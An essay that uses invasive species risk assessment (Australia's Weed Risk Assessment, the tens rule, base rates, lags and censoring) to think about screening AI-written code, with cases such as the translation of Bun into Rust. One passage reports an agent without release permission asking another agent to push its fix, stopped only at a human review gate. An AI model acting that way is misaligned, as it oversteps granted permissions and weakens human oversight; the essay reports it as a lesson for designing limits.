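# Screening AI-written code and AI-made changes for delayed, indirect harm: lessons from invasive species risk assessment

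## What is screened before release, and for what kind of harm

Screening means using the information available before an item's release to decide whether to accept it, reject it or study it further. Border authorities screen plants and animals that people want to import. Software teams screen changes to a program before customers receive them, and AI systems now write a large share of those changes. In the difficult cases in both fields, the item looks harmless when it is screened, and any damage comes months or decades later, often through something else the item affected, such as another species or program.

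Ecologists have a longer record of screening before release than reviewers of AI-written code, who have worked at scale for only a few years. Australia, for instance, has scored proposed plant imports with a questionnaire, the Weed Risk Assessment (WRA), since 1997, so researchers have had time to compare its results with how the plants later behaved.

### The four steps of an invasion

An introduced species is one that people have brought, on purpose or by accident, to a region where it did not live before. Once it reproduces there unaided it is established, and once it spreads it is invasive. Fewer species reach each step than reached the one before. Lodge, Simonin and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Analysis and Bioeconomics of Invasive Species to Inform Policy and Management*, gave each step its own probability, added a fourth step for impact, and multiplied:

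P(introduction) × P(establishment) × P(spread) × P(impact) = P(harm)

The first factor depends largely on how the species travels. It is close to 1 for an animal in the pet trade, because pets often escape and owners often release them. It may be much lower for an animal that occasionally clings to a ship's hull.

An ornamental shrub might have a 0.8 chance of escaping from gardens, a 0.5 chance of establishing if it escapes, a 0.2 chance of spreading if it establishes, and a 0.5 chance of doing real damage if it spreads. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 4% chance of harm. Multiplying that by the size of the damage gives the expected damage, which a decision maker can compare with the cost of acting. If the damage would be $50 million, the expected damage is $2 million, and a rule that halved the chance of escape would be worth up to $1 million. If nobody acts until the shrub is established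 in the wild, the first two probabilities become 1, the chance of harm rises to 10%, and managers can only try to reduce spread and impact. Lodge and colleagues judged management at those later stages to be harder and more expensive.

Lodge and colleagues treated the steps as independent, but the traits that let a plant establish, such as fast growth or tolerance of poor soil, may well help it spread too. Multiplying the four figures still gives an exact result if each is the chance of passing a step given that the species has passed the earlier ones, as in the shrub example. The result can be wrong when an analyst takes the figures from four studies of different sets of species.

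Researchers also disagree about what "invasive" means. Lodge and colleagues adopted the US government's definition, under which an invasive species is a non-native one that does harm or is likely to. In *The impacts of biological invasions*, Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2025) argued that the word should refer to spread, partly because nobody has assessed the impact of many species, and partly because pollution or habitat change can cause the damage that people blame on a non-native species. A plant that has spread across a continent without doing harm is invasive under the second definition but not the first, so two studies can report different rates from the same list of plants.

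Harm is just as hard to define. According to Haubrock and colleagues, two non-native spinefoot fishes have turned algal forests on Mediterranean reefs into bare rock, but they also rank first in Cyprus by both volume and value of catch. Lodge and colleagues dealt with such cases by subtracting the benefits from the harm. That is sensible in principle, but someone still has to decide how to weigh damage to the reef against the value of the fishery.

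### What counts as an AI-made change

An AI-made change is something an AI system has produced, whether code, a patch, training data or a modification to an AI system. These changes come into use in quite different ways.

*How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Jason Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, describes an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that responds to alerts about live systems. The agent reads the logs, looks for the cause and sometimes writes a fix, but it has no permission to release what it has written. After one model upgrade, it asked a second agent, which could write code, to push the fix. The attempt got as far as a human review gate. Clinton concluded that an agent's limits have to account for the other agents it can reach.

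AI systems also change the tools that agents run on. Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). Claude Code runs on Bun, a program that executes JavaScript. In May 2026 Claude translated all of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that versions of Claude Code released since 17 June use the translation.

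Machine-written training data is text that one model produces and developers use to train another. A company might have a large model write a hundred thousand sample answers to customers' questions and train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate them. The samples never run as a program, so a flaw in them may only become visible in the behaviour of the model trained on them, after people have stopped looking at the samples.

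### Delayed harm and indirect harm

Some defects show up at once, such as a misspelt command that stops a program from compiling. Others appear only in particular circumstances, as some did after Bun was translated into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), reported 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before the translation and failed after it. The translated program had passed Bun's entire test suite, which makes more than a million checks, before the merge. Sumner's team has since fixed all 19 regressions.

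One regression came from a placeholder value. Bun stores long filenames in a list that overflows into extra blocks of memory. The translated code set the size of those blocks to 64, with a comment that a later phase of the work would supply the proper value, which was 2,048 in the original. This reduced the maximum number of filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272. Small projects would never come near the new limit, but some real projects reached it, and Bun crashed on them. In another case, the translation put a necessary instruction inside a check that the compiler strips out of release versions. The program therefore worked in the debug version, where a developer would normally look for the fault, but failed in the version that users received.

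Harms differ in their route as well as their timing. Harm is direct when the item itself does the damage, as when European rabbits ate crops in the Balearic Islands during the reign of Augustus and helped cause a famine. Harm is indirect when it reaches its victim through a third party. Introduced honeybees pollinate crops around the world, but Haubrock and colleagues noted that they also threaten native insects and disturb the pollination of native plants. A wildflower that sets less seed because the bees have displaced its usual pollinator is harmed indirectly.

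In software, the third party is typically a later program that depends on the changed code. For example, a fault in Bun could affect Claude Code users who have never heard of Bun. Harm could also spread less obviously through the instruction files Clinton describes, which contain Anthropic's secure-coding rules and which Claude follows when it writes code. When an agent discovers a new class of bug, the relevant file is updated so that future code avoids it. A mistaken line in such a file would break nothing when it was added, but it would affect the code Claude wrote afterwards.

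Delayed harm is often also indirect, but either can occur without the other. The filename limit caused delayed, direct harm, since the people it hurt were running Bun. If an update to a shared library breaks somebody else's program the same afternoon, the harm is indirect and immediate. Harm that is both delayed and indirect is the hardest for a reviewer, because the item shows no fault when tested alone and the eventual victim has no obvious reason to trace the problem back to it.

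### More changes than people can read

Reviewers at leading laboratories don't now have time to follow each change into everything that depends on it. According to Anthropic (2026), the company merged (accepted into its shared code) an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure looks more like a peak than an average. The company's chart, as described in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026), shows about 17,000 changes a day in early September, nearly seven times the May average, and 30,401 on the 9th.

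According to Clinton, Claude wrote about 80% of the code merged at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that, by the chief executive's figures, AI generated 75% of Google's new code as of April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall. Google's engineers approve that code. Both companies produced their own numbers and may count differently, so the direction of change is more informative than a comparison between the companies.

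The problem is most acute when a whole program is rewritten. Under Sumner's supervision, up to 64 Claude agents at a time translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, adding 1,009,272 lines to the project. Someone reading one line every three seconds for eight hours a day would need about 105 working days to read them all, without stopping to think. Sumner relied on the test suite and on other copies of Claude, at least two for every piece of code, which saw only the change and were instructed to find faults in it.

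GitHub took a slower route with the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the company moved it to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, with human review of 128 pull requests (proposed changes submitted for inspection before merging). That is still an average of more than 6,000 lines per request. Stephen Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) says a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents.

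The practical response has been to ration human review. Wang reported that on the Claude Code team, automated tests and AI reviewers examine every pull request, and a classifier then decides whether it needs approval from two people, one or none, although some parts of the code always require a person. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one human involved, who may be the author. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team also believes nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. If that is right, foreseeing an indirect effect depends heavily on how good the automated checks are.

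### How to measure a screen

Suppose 1,000 emails reach a spam filter and 10 of them are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of all items screened that would do harm if let through, is 1%. If the filter blocks 9 of the 10 fraudulent emails, its sensitivity, the share of harmful items it rejects, is 90%. If it delivers 891 of the 990 legitimate emails, its specificity, the share of harmless items it accepts, is also 90%.

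That sounds like a good filter. But it has blocked 99 honest emails along with the 9 frauds, so only 9 of the 108 blocked messages, about 8%, deserved it. That last figure is the positive predictive value: the share of rejected items that really would have been harmful. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

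The same filter does far better where fraud is common. If 300 of 1,000 emails were fraudulent, it would block 270 frauds and 70 honest messages, for a positive predictive value of 79%. Knowing that a screen is "90% accurate" is therefore of little use without knowing the base rate.

Published figures on code review rarely supply all of these quantities. Clinton estimated that Anthropic's present automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. This is an estimate of sensitivity on a hard sample, since all of those bugs had passed the checks in use at the time. It does not measure specificity, because a list of past incidents contains no harmless changes that the checks might have wrongly stopped.

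The lag is the time between an item's release and the first sign of spread or harm. If a plumber fits a pipe badly in March and a stain appears on the ceiling in October, the lag is seven months. In ecology, Haubrock and colleagues named long lags among the reasons why the impacts of many species remain uncertain. These include the lags of "sleeper populations", which go unnoticed before their effects appear.

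Censoring means that observation ends before the event has happened. If a manufacturer tests 100 light bulbs for 1,000 hours and 60 are still burning, it knows that those 60 last longer than 1,000 hours, but not how much longer. Likewise, seeing no harm during the period watched doesn't show that something is harmless.

Censoring may affect one of the more encouraging figures from Anthropic. Wang reported that between June and September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert (undo after merging) fell by more than 40%. Better review may well explain the drop, but the changes had unequal time to cause trouble before the post appeared on 15 October. Those merged in June had at least three and a half months, while those merged in late September had a few weeks. Unless reverts were counted over the same length of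 time for both months, September's share would look lower even if nothing had improved. Reverts also reflect only harm that somebody noticed and traced to its source, which leaves out much of the delayed and indirect kind.

When items have been observed for different lengths of time, statisticians compare those still at risk. The hazard ratio compares how likely an event is at any moment in two groups, among members that have not yet had it. If one brand of bulb has a hazard ratio of 2 against another, a bulb of the first brand that is still burning is twice as likely to fail in the next hour as a surviving bulb of the second. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Bulbs still burning when the test stops count only for the hours they were observed.

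## Tests of plant screening on past introductions

It could take fifty years to learn whether a plant screen works, so researchers test the WRA on past introductions. They take plants that reached a country long ago, answer the questions about each one as if an importer had just applied to bring it in, and compare the result with what happened after the plant arrived. Researchers report that the screen does well in most of these tests. The tests' common weakness is that the people answering the questions can usually find out how the plant turned out.

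### How the questionnaire works

Until the late 1990s, Australian officials checked proposed plants against a list of species prohibited because they were weeds in other countries or might bring in pests and diseases. A plant not known for either problem could come in. According to the Australian Department of Agriculture, a 1996 review of quarantine concluded that the list did not do enough to keep out new weeds. The government endorsed the WRA in April 1997 and soon afterwards reversed the rule, so a plant species may now enter only if it is on a permitted list. A new species joins that list only if a WRA assessment rates its weed potential as low. Species already in the country that no authority was trying to contain stayed on the permitted list.

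Assessors answer up to 49 questions about a plant. Thirteen concern its biogeography and history, including which climates suit it and whether it is a weed elsewhere. Twelve concern undesirable traits, such as thorns or toxicity to animals, and the other 24 concern its biology and ecology, such as how it reproduces and how its seeds travel.

*Studies on Weed Risk Assessment* (Smith, 1999), a thesis that re-tested the system, describes its scoring. A "yes" to a question about a weedy trait adds to the score, and a "no" adds nothing or subtracts a point. Assessors may leave questions blank but must answer at least ten: two on biogeography and history, two on undesirable traits and six on the rest. A total below 1 means "accept" and a total above 6 means "reject". A total from 1 to 6 means "evaluate further", and the plant stays out unless more information shows that the risk is acceptably low.

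Gamba grass shows how quickly points build up. *New pasture plants intensify invasive species risk* (Driscoll, Catford and colleagues, 2014) reports that this African pasture grass now makes wildfires in northern Australia five times as intense. If an importer proposed it today as a new species, two questions about climate would add 2 points each, since it clearly suits the north. It would get 1 more point for each of three other traits: farmers sow it on purpose, it produces viable seed, and it is a grass. These five answers total 7 points, which is enough for rejection before the other 44 questions are answered.

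Later answers could lower the total, but any other grass that farmers want to sow in a suitable part of Australia would also start from 7, however harmless it was. Most other seed-bearing imports would start from 6, and to be accepted they would have to lose a net six points or more on the remaining questions. Smith concluded that the burden of proof falls on the importer. Leaving either of the two climate questions blank also counts against a plant, because a blank answer scores the full 2 points.

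The WRA adds up points for resemblance to known weeds, so its score is not a probability of harm. Lodge and colleagues' formula, by contrast, has separate terms for establishment, spread and impact. Smith noted that the WRA covers only the first stage of a formal risk assessment, identifying the hazard, and leaves out how much damage the plant would do.

### The test on 370 plants

The designers tested the system on 370 plants already growing in Australia, ranging from crops to declared noxious weeds. Paul Pheloung reported the results in 1995, and Pheloung, Williams and Halloy described the system in a journal paper in 1999. Pheloung classified the plants by averaging the opinions of twelve weed scientists, though as few as two of them rated some plants. On these averages, 84 plants were non-weeds, 153 were minor weeds and 133 were serious weeds.

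Smith reused the same completed questionnaires but reclassified the plants, counting a plant as a weed if it appeared in any of several published lists. This gave 236 weeds and 134 non-weeds.

| Result of the WRA | Weeds as rated by the panel | Weeds according to published lists |
|---|---|---|
| Weeds rejected outright | 70% | 75% |
| Non-weeds accepted outright | 54% | 40% |
| All plants decided correctly outright | 65% | 62% |
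| Correct if holding a weed for further evaluation counts as a success | 85% | 76% |

These are averages over subsamples, with margins of error of 4 to 8 percentage points. They imply that, by the panel's ratings, the WRA rejected or held about 94% of the weeds and accepted the rest. It did much worse with harmless plants, accepting only about half at the first attempt, and fewer if the published lists are right.

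The 85% is not much better than the 77% accuracy of rejecting every plant, since the panel rated 286 of the 370 as weeds. Rejecting every plant would also have beaten the WRA's 65% for outright decisions. It is therefore better to look at the rates for weeds and non-weeds separately.

Those separate rates still depend on who decides what a weed is. Of the 134 plants that the published lists left out, the panel considered 53 to be minor weeds and 14 to be serious ones. The lists also included 17 of the 84 plants that the panel considered non-weeds, nearly all as weeds of natural areas. Smith suggested that some plants might have become more important after the lists appeared.

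The WRA was weak on minor weeds from the start. Pheloung's own comparison found that the WRA caught serious weeds about as well as the previous quarantine procedure and left fewer plants undecided, but that it recommended letting in more minor weeds. Smith pointed out that nobody had compared the money saved by evaluating fewer plants with the cost of controlling those extra weeds indefinitely.

### Tests in other places

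Because the WRA questionnaire was calibrated in Australia, it needed testing elsewhere. *Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* (Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues, 2008) compared tests from New Zealand, Hawaii alone, Hawaii with other Pacific islands, the Czech Republic, Japan's Bonin Islands and Florida. On average, the WRA correctly identified 90% of major invaders and 70% of non-invaders.

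Some of that 30% were placed in the "evaluate further" group rather than wrongly rejected. Four of the tests used a second screen to try to shrink this group. In a talk the same year, *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment*, Gordon (2008) reported that the second screen cut the undecided share from 27% to 10%. Gordon also warned that the tests do not show how a screen would affect importers in the United States.

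An error rate for minor invaders is harder to give because people can reasonably disagree about whether letting one in is a mistake. When Gordon and colleagues counted minor invaders as invasive, a species of unknown potential had a better than 80% chance of being correctly accepted or rejected. This is again an overall figure, and it may not hold for real applications, where harmful plants are much rarer than in the tests. But the results were similar on islands and continents and in tropical and temperate climates, and Gordon and colleagues concluded that the system was ready for use as a first screen in new regions.

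*How robust is the Australian Weed Risk Assessment protocol* (2012) applied the WRA to 115 species of pine in New Zealand and Great Britain. This was a harder test than earlier ones because the WRA had to distinguish between fairly similar plants. The researchers then asked whether the scores predicted which species people had introduced, which of those had naturalised (established), and how far the naturalised ones had spread.

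The scores separated the species at the first two stages but not at the third. This is a serious limitation, because a pine that seeds itself around the edge of a plantation is much less of a problem than one that covers a mountainside. The result for introduction is also odd, because the WRA is not meant to predict which trees foresters will choose. The researchers found that people had tended to pick pines that were likely to naturalise and had then planted many of them for timber. Some of what looks like a plant's own success may therefore come from people choosing it and planting it widely.

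### Five flaws in the tests

Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, thought the published accuracy rates suspiciously high. Whether a plant invades depends on its genes, the place it arrives in and chance, and chance depends a good deal on how many individuals people bring in, how often and to how many sites. A questionnaire mostly about the plant leaves out much of this. Some ecologists had gone further and called prediction futile. Lonsdale, who had supervised Smith's thesis, borrowed medical researchers' standards for diagnostic tests and listed five ways evaluations of pest screens can go wrong.

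**Unrepresentative samples.** Evaluators often build a screen with some plants and test it on others from the same set. That set tends to be rich in notorious pests and obviously harmless species, which are easy to tell apart, so the test can make the screen look more accurate than it is. Lonsdale would prefer to start with a large group of incoming plants, find out which became weeds, and randomly sample both the weeds and the non-weeds. Different people would then apply a screen built with other plants.

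The sample of 370 plants contained few harmless grasses or daisies, although these two families supply a third of Australia's noxious weeds. Going by the published lists, the WRA accepted none of these harmless plants. This is not surprising for the grasses, because a grass that people sow starts with 7 points. The WRA also did poorly with legumes, rejecting only 40% of the weedy ones and accepting only 28% of the harmless ones. Breeders and nurseries apply to import many grasses and legumes, so the WRA's average results on the sample probably overstate how well it performs on real applications.

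The main reply comes from Onderdonk, Gordon and colleagues (2010), in *Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system*. They agreed that tests in different regions had used different proportions of weeds and had required different amounts of evidence before answering a question. But when they varied factors like these in their Florida data, overall accuracy changed relatively little. This makes it less likely that the good results were due to one team's methods. It does not fully answer Lonsdale, because reanalysing the same sample cannot show how well the system works on kinds of plants missing from it.

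The Australian test was not blinded. Four of the five people who filled in the questionnaires had also sat on the panel that decided which plants were weeds, whereas in a good medical trial the person who reads the test does not know the patient's diagnosis. Someone who thinks a plant is harmful may well be more likely to tick "yes" when an answer is doubtful.

Smith's published lists offer a partial check because they did not come from the panel. Using them lowered the share of outright decisions that were correct only slightly, from 65% to 62%, though acceptance of harmless plants fell more. If the assessors' opinions had driven the whole result, one might expect larger drops. But the lists replaced only the panel's classification of plants as harmful or harmless. The same people had still filled in the questionnaires, knowing each plant's reputation.

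Peter Williams, one of the WRA's designers, offered a different defence, arguing that experts' ratings varied widely, mostly according to how useful they thought the plant was, whereas the WRA score ignores usefulness. If he's right, some of the plants the WRA seemed to misjudge really are weeds, which the panel had excused because they were useful.

Evaluators may leave out species about which too little is known to complete the questionnaire, but these are the plants a border official would most like help with. They are also likely to score badly, because a harmless plant needs "no" answers to score below 1 point, and nobody can give those answers without evidence. Smith found that accepted species had more answers on average than rejected or undecided ones. Species that the panel rated as non-weeds but the WRA rejected had the fewest, with an average of 23. Leaving out poorly known plants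 would therefore tend to remove false alarms and make the screen look better.

**Traits measured after introduction.** Plants often have different traits in a new country, where they have escaped the insects and diseases that attack them at home. An evaluator who looks up how much seed a plant sets in a study of the invaded region is using information that would not have existed when the plant was imported. A fair test would use only measurements from the native range. One study of Spanish plants, described below, did this and had more modest results than the WRA.

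Two species of thistle are not independent evidence, because they inherited many traits from the same ancestor. Smith gave an example from another screen, which used three traits to predict which pines are invasive: seed mass, the age at which a tree first reproduces and the interval between large seed crops. Its designers built it on 24 species, and nearly all the invasive ones came from one branch of the genus. On 34 other species, it correctly identified 70% of the invasive pines and 57% of the non-invasive ones. Simply classifying every species in that branch as invasive would have worked at least as well, without measuring any traits.

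The WRA did better in a similar check. Smith compared weeds with non-weeds at separate branching points in the plant family tree, so that a large group of similar weeds could not dominate the result. In the broad group that includes the daisies, the weeds scored higher in all 20 comparisons. Scores also rose with weediness among the grasses, but the difference among legumes was not statistically significant. So the WRA's scores reflect more than how closely plants are related, at least outside the legumes. Smith added that harmless grasses might score lower than weedy ones and still be above the threshold for rejection.

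Some species take hundreds of years to become invasive, so a plant's record to date is an unreliable test of the WRA's decision. This lag could make the WRA look either less or more accurate than it is. A plant that it rejected and that now seems harmless may later become a weed, and so may a plant that it accepted.

Perhaps the most persuasive defence of the WRA comes from Caley, Lonsdale and Pheloung, who include a critic and a designer of the system. In *Quantifying uncertainty in predictions of invasiveness* (2006), they wrote that its outcomes do not always classify weeds accurately, but make sense if letting in a weed by mistake is very costly. On this view, a government may choose to accept a false alarm rate of 30%, and the debate is then about how much weeds cost and how much is lost by wrongly rejecting harmless plants.

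### How much depends on the plant's record elsewhere

A plant that has invaded several countries is likely to invade another with a suitable climate. Officials knew this long before the WRA, and much of the old prohibited list was based on it. The questionnaire was also supposed to catch plants that had not yet caused trouble anywhere. It is hard to tell from the accuracy rates whether it does, because most of the weeds in a retrospective test are already well known as weeds.

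In the study of pines, every score was calculated a second time without information on whether the species had naturalised in other countries. The WRA's success in predicting naturalisation depended on that information. The researchers concluded that the system may be unable to distinguish between closely related species without it, and that officials should be cautious about using the system where such records are lacking.

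Weber, Panetta and colleagues (2009), in *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from Australia's past decisions. They used classification trees, which sort cases one question at a time, to find which of 35 variables were most closely associated with WRA outcomes. A tree with only five variables matched the full questionnaire's outcome for 71% of species. The five were whether people spread the plant by accident, whether it has weedy relatives in the same genus, whether it is a weed elsewhere, whether it tolerates or benefits from cutting, cultivation or fire, and whether it can grow from fragments.

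"Weed elsewhere" was not the first question in that tree, and Weber and colleagues took this as a sign that the WRA can flag plants with no history of weediness. They then removed the variables that involve people. A tree using four of the remaining variables (climate, the ability to reproduce within a year, self-fertilisation and tolerance of damage) still agreed with the WRA for 65% of species.

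The loss of only six percentage points is encouraging, but both figures measure agreement with the WRA, not with what the plants did later, so a tree that matched every WRA verdict could also repeat all of its mistakes. The order of the questions is also weak evidence, because two of the five variables in the fuller tree concern the reputation of the plant or its relatives.

Other work also suggests that a few answers account for most of the screening's accuracy. According to Lonsdale, a study by Caley and Kuhnert (2006) showed that assessors could drop most of the questions with little loss of accuracy. Smith likewise found some questions that assessors could do without. A shorter form would be quicker to fill in, but a single wrong answer would matter more.

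Machine-learning models still depend on records of past invasions. Ecologists Julissa Rojas-Sandoval, of the University of Connecticut, and Michael Willig worked with astrophysicist Daniel Anglés-Alcázar to adapt methods for classifying galaxies. They trained models on more than 1,000 plant species introduced to 15 Caribbean islands, using data on each plant's biology, habitat preferences and history of invasion. *Using machine learning to predict invasion success*, Rojas-Sandoval's 2026 article in The Applied Ecologist, reports an accuracy of over 90%.

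UConn Today's *A New AI-Based Method to Help Prevent Biological Invasions* (2025) reports that strong predictors included a history of causing problems in several places, the ability to reproduce in more than one way, and several generations in a season. Rojas-Sandoval presented the models as a complement to expert assessment and said the next step was to train them with data from other regions. The 90% is an overall figure, so it should be treated with the same caution as the 85% in Australia.

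The best evidence on what still predicts invasion without the record comes from southern Spain. Galán Díaz and colleagues, in *Which features at home make a plant prone to become invasive*, studied 149 common species in their native region and checked which had colonised other parts of the world with a Mediterranean climate. The best predictors were a large native range and the ability to live in a variety of climates. Colonisers also grew faster and flowered for longer.

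According to Botany One's *Can you predict a successful invasive species before it invades* (2023), a model built on such features distinguished colonisers from non-colonisers with just over 73% accuracy. Accuracy fell to just under 59% when the model also had to distinguish the stages of invasion. Some drop is expected with more categories, but the pattern resembles the one for pines, where predicting which species would establish was easier than predicting which would spread.

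These percentages come from different plants and different methods, so the difference between them does not show exactly how much the record contributes. They suggest that traits alone provide some information, but not enough to match the headline figures for the WRA.

The absence of a record of invasion is also ambiguous, because it is evidence of safety only if the plant has had a chance to escape. It is strong evidence for a plant that gardeners have grown in thirty countries without its escaping, but no evidence for one that has never left its native valley. A bad record becomes available only after another country has suffered the damage, so a screen that relies on such records works best for countries that import a plant after others have.

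### New varieties, which have no record

A newly bred pasture grass is more like an AI-made change than a wild species is, because somebody produced it recently and nobody has seen how it behaves once released. Driscoll and colleagues examined how governments and seed producers handle such plants. They surveyed 17 organisations that develop or sell pasture plants, in eight countries on six continents.

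Of 178 kinds of plant that these organisations developed or promoted, 141 were already known as weeds somewhere in the world. In a random sample of 35, 13 were recognised as weeds of natural areas in the country where the organisation was working on them. Only one of the 17 organisations, an Australian research centre, carried out formal weed risk assessments of the plants it promoted. It stopped promoting any it rated as very high risk, but the programme did not receive continued funding.

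The regulations also mostly failed to cover these plants, because almost all the rules applied to whole species and took effect at the border. A new variety of a permitted species faced few obstacles to import, and one bred inside the country faced no assessment. Canada was a partial exception. Breeders there could voluntarily submit plants with new traits, but nobody had submitted a conventionally bred one.

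A new variety may survive outside the paddock more easily than its parent, even if the two are nearly the same plant, because breeders select for faster growth and for tolerance of drought, disease or poor soil. Some breeders add symbiotic fungi or bacteria for the same purpose. New varieties may also interbreed with weeds already in the area, giving those weeds a wider range of genes to adapt with. In one experiment, a brome grass introduced to the United States for pasture adapted quickly to drier conditions when researchers raised the level of carbon dioxide.

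The WRA is not well suited to catching this. An assessor scoring the new variety would presumably answer the questions about history from what is known of the parent species. If the parent had caused no problems, the variety would get the same favorable answers. The breeder's improvements would affect only a handful of answers about traits, most of them worth about a point, even though they are why the variety is being released and the main reason to think it might behave differently from its parent.

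Driscoll and colleagues showed that the conditions exist for new varieties to increase the risk of invasion. They did not count how often a new variety had invaded where the old one had failed, so the size of the added risk remains unknown. The risk also differs between places. The two Czech companies in the survey promoted 14 native plants and 7 foreign ones, and none of the 21 was regarded as invasive in the Czech Republic.

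Stone, Byrne and Virtue noted in *An environmental weed risk assessment model for Australian forage improvement programs* (2008) that Australia had strict border controls but no national procedure for assessing the weed risk of species already in the country. They designed an assessment for breeding programmes to use on new species and varieties.

Driscoll and colleagues proposed a broader arrangement. Governments would keep a list of prohibited species and varieties, and would require a risk assessment for every new plant. Researchers would then test the plants that passed in field trials to see whether they invaded the surrounding land. Field trials sometimes miss a plant's ability to invade, so monitoring would continue after release, with the means to remove the plant quickly if it began to spread. Finally, the industry would pay to control any variety that became a weed. At the time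 of the survey the public paid, which left breeders with little financial reason to check beforehand whether a variety might become one.

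## How often introduced species become invasive, and when rejecting one pays

Weeds made up about three-quarters of the plants in the original Australian test. They are much rarer among the plants that importers propose, so a rejection at the border is less likely to be right than one in the test. A government therefore needs to know how often introduced species become invasive, and roughly what a weed costs and a harmless plant is worth. Ecologists have counted invasions for decades and still report very different rates, and the monetary values are even harder to estimate.

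### The tens rule

The best-known estimate is the tens rule, which the ecologist Mark Williamson developed in the 1980s and 1990s. Under this rule, about 10% of introduced species establish and about 10% of those become invasive, so about one introduced species in 100 becomes invasive. Williamson allowed anything from 5% to 20% at each step, so the overall share could be as low as 0.25% or as high as 4%. A longer version adds an earlier step, in which about 10% of the species that people carry to a new region escape into the wild.

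The tens rule began as a generalisation from small groups of species in Great Britain and Australia, according to *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), an article from NE CASC, a climate research centre in the north-eastern United States. Larger counts have mostly contradicted the rule.

Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, checked which of all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent had been introduced to the other. About half of the introduced species had established, and about half of those had spread. About a quarter of introduced vertebrates therefore became invasive, 25 times what the tens rule predicts. European species did no better in North America than North American species did in Europe, so the high rate doesn't come from one unusually invasive set of animals. Few species passed the first step, since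 people had introduced only about 5% of the native vertebrates in either direction. Jeschke and Strayer concluded that the way to control invasive vertebrates is to introduce fewer of them.

A worldwide count gave similar results. *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke, 2008) found that 79% of introduced mammals had established and 63% of those had become invasive, compared with 50% and 34% for birds. So roughly half of introduced mammals and a sixth of introduced birds became invasive. Aquatic species also establish often. Of 123 introduced to six European countries, an average of 63% established, according to *Introduction pathways and establishment rates of invasive aquatic species in Europe*.

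Land plants come closer to the tens rule, but they also tend to exceed it. In *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024) assembled records of 9,501 established plants and 2,924 invasive ones, counting a plant as invasive if it had negative impacts. The share of established plants that were invasive averaged 17% for countries and 25% for continents. In the places with the best records, the share ranged from 7.2% to 33.8%. They called the tens rule a poor general estimate for plants. Their study tests only the second half of the rule, because it starts from plants that had already established.

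*Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues, 2012) collected 74 published tests of the rule. Fifty concerned establishment, 17 concerned spread, and only seven concerned the step from transport to release. The paper counted a success rate between 5% and 20% as support and a rate above 25% as evidence against. Any other rate, including one below 5%, counted as undecided. This scoring was, if anything, lenient, because a study could count against the rule only by finding too many successes. The rule was still among the less well supported of the six hypotheses the paper examined.

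### Why the counts disagree

Australia's figures fit the tens rule fairly well. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Reasons for the WRA system* gives close to 29,000 introduced plant species, of which about 3,300 have naturalised and about 500 are proclaimed weeds. So about 11% of introduced species have naturalised, and about 15% of those are proclaimed weeds, or 1.7% of all introduced species.

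The second figure depends heavily on what "invasive" means. *Temporal introduction patterns of invasive alien plant species to Australia* counts 132 invasive species under a stricter definition, which requires that a plant has spread rapidly and generally involves serious effects on the environment or farming. With that count, the invasion rate among the same 3,300 naturalised plants falls from 15% to 4%, and the share of all introduced plants falls from 1.7% to about 0.5%. The counts come from different years, but most of the gap comes from the definition. A legal list may include a plant because it is a nuisance in one district, while the stricter list is closer to what most people mean by an invasion.

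The rate also depends on the size of the region, partly because a plant that is invasive in only one place counts as invasive for the whole region. Suppose the same 100 plants have established in two neighbouring countries and 17 are invasive in each. If nine plants are invasive in both, the two countries together have 25 invasive plants out of 100. Treating the countries as one region raises the rate from 17% to 25% without any change in the plants.

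Some places may also be easier to invade. Pfadenhauer and Bradley found higher rates of plant invasion on islands than on mainlands, and higher rates in the tropics, which many ecologists had thought resistant. Jeschke found no significant relationship between the size of an island or continent and the success of mammals and birds there. The findings may differ because plants and animals invade differently or because the two studies defined invasion differently.

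Unrecorded failures are a more serious problem. Suppose people release 100 species and 10 establish. Those 10 can still be found today. The other 90 died out, and perhaps only 10 of them were recorded in a ship's log or a landowner's diary. A historian would then count 20 introductions and 10 successes, and report an establishment rate of 50% when the true rate was 10%.

This could explain some of the gap between the tens rule and the vertebrate studies, though probably not all of it. In the Cary Institute's *Undesirable expatriates*, Jeschke explained that the team chose larger vertebrates because their introductions were better recorded, often because they were deliberate. Better records reduce the problem of missing failures, but deliberate introductions bring a different bias because people help the animals succeed. For example, people who want pheasants to shoot release healthy birds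 in suitable country and try again if they die, while a snail carried by accident in a ballast tank gets no such help.

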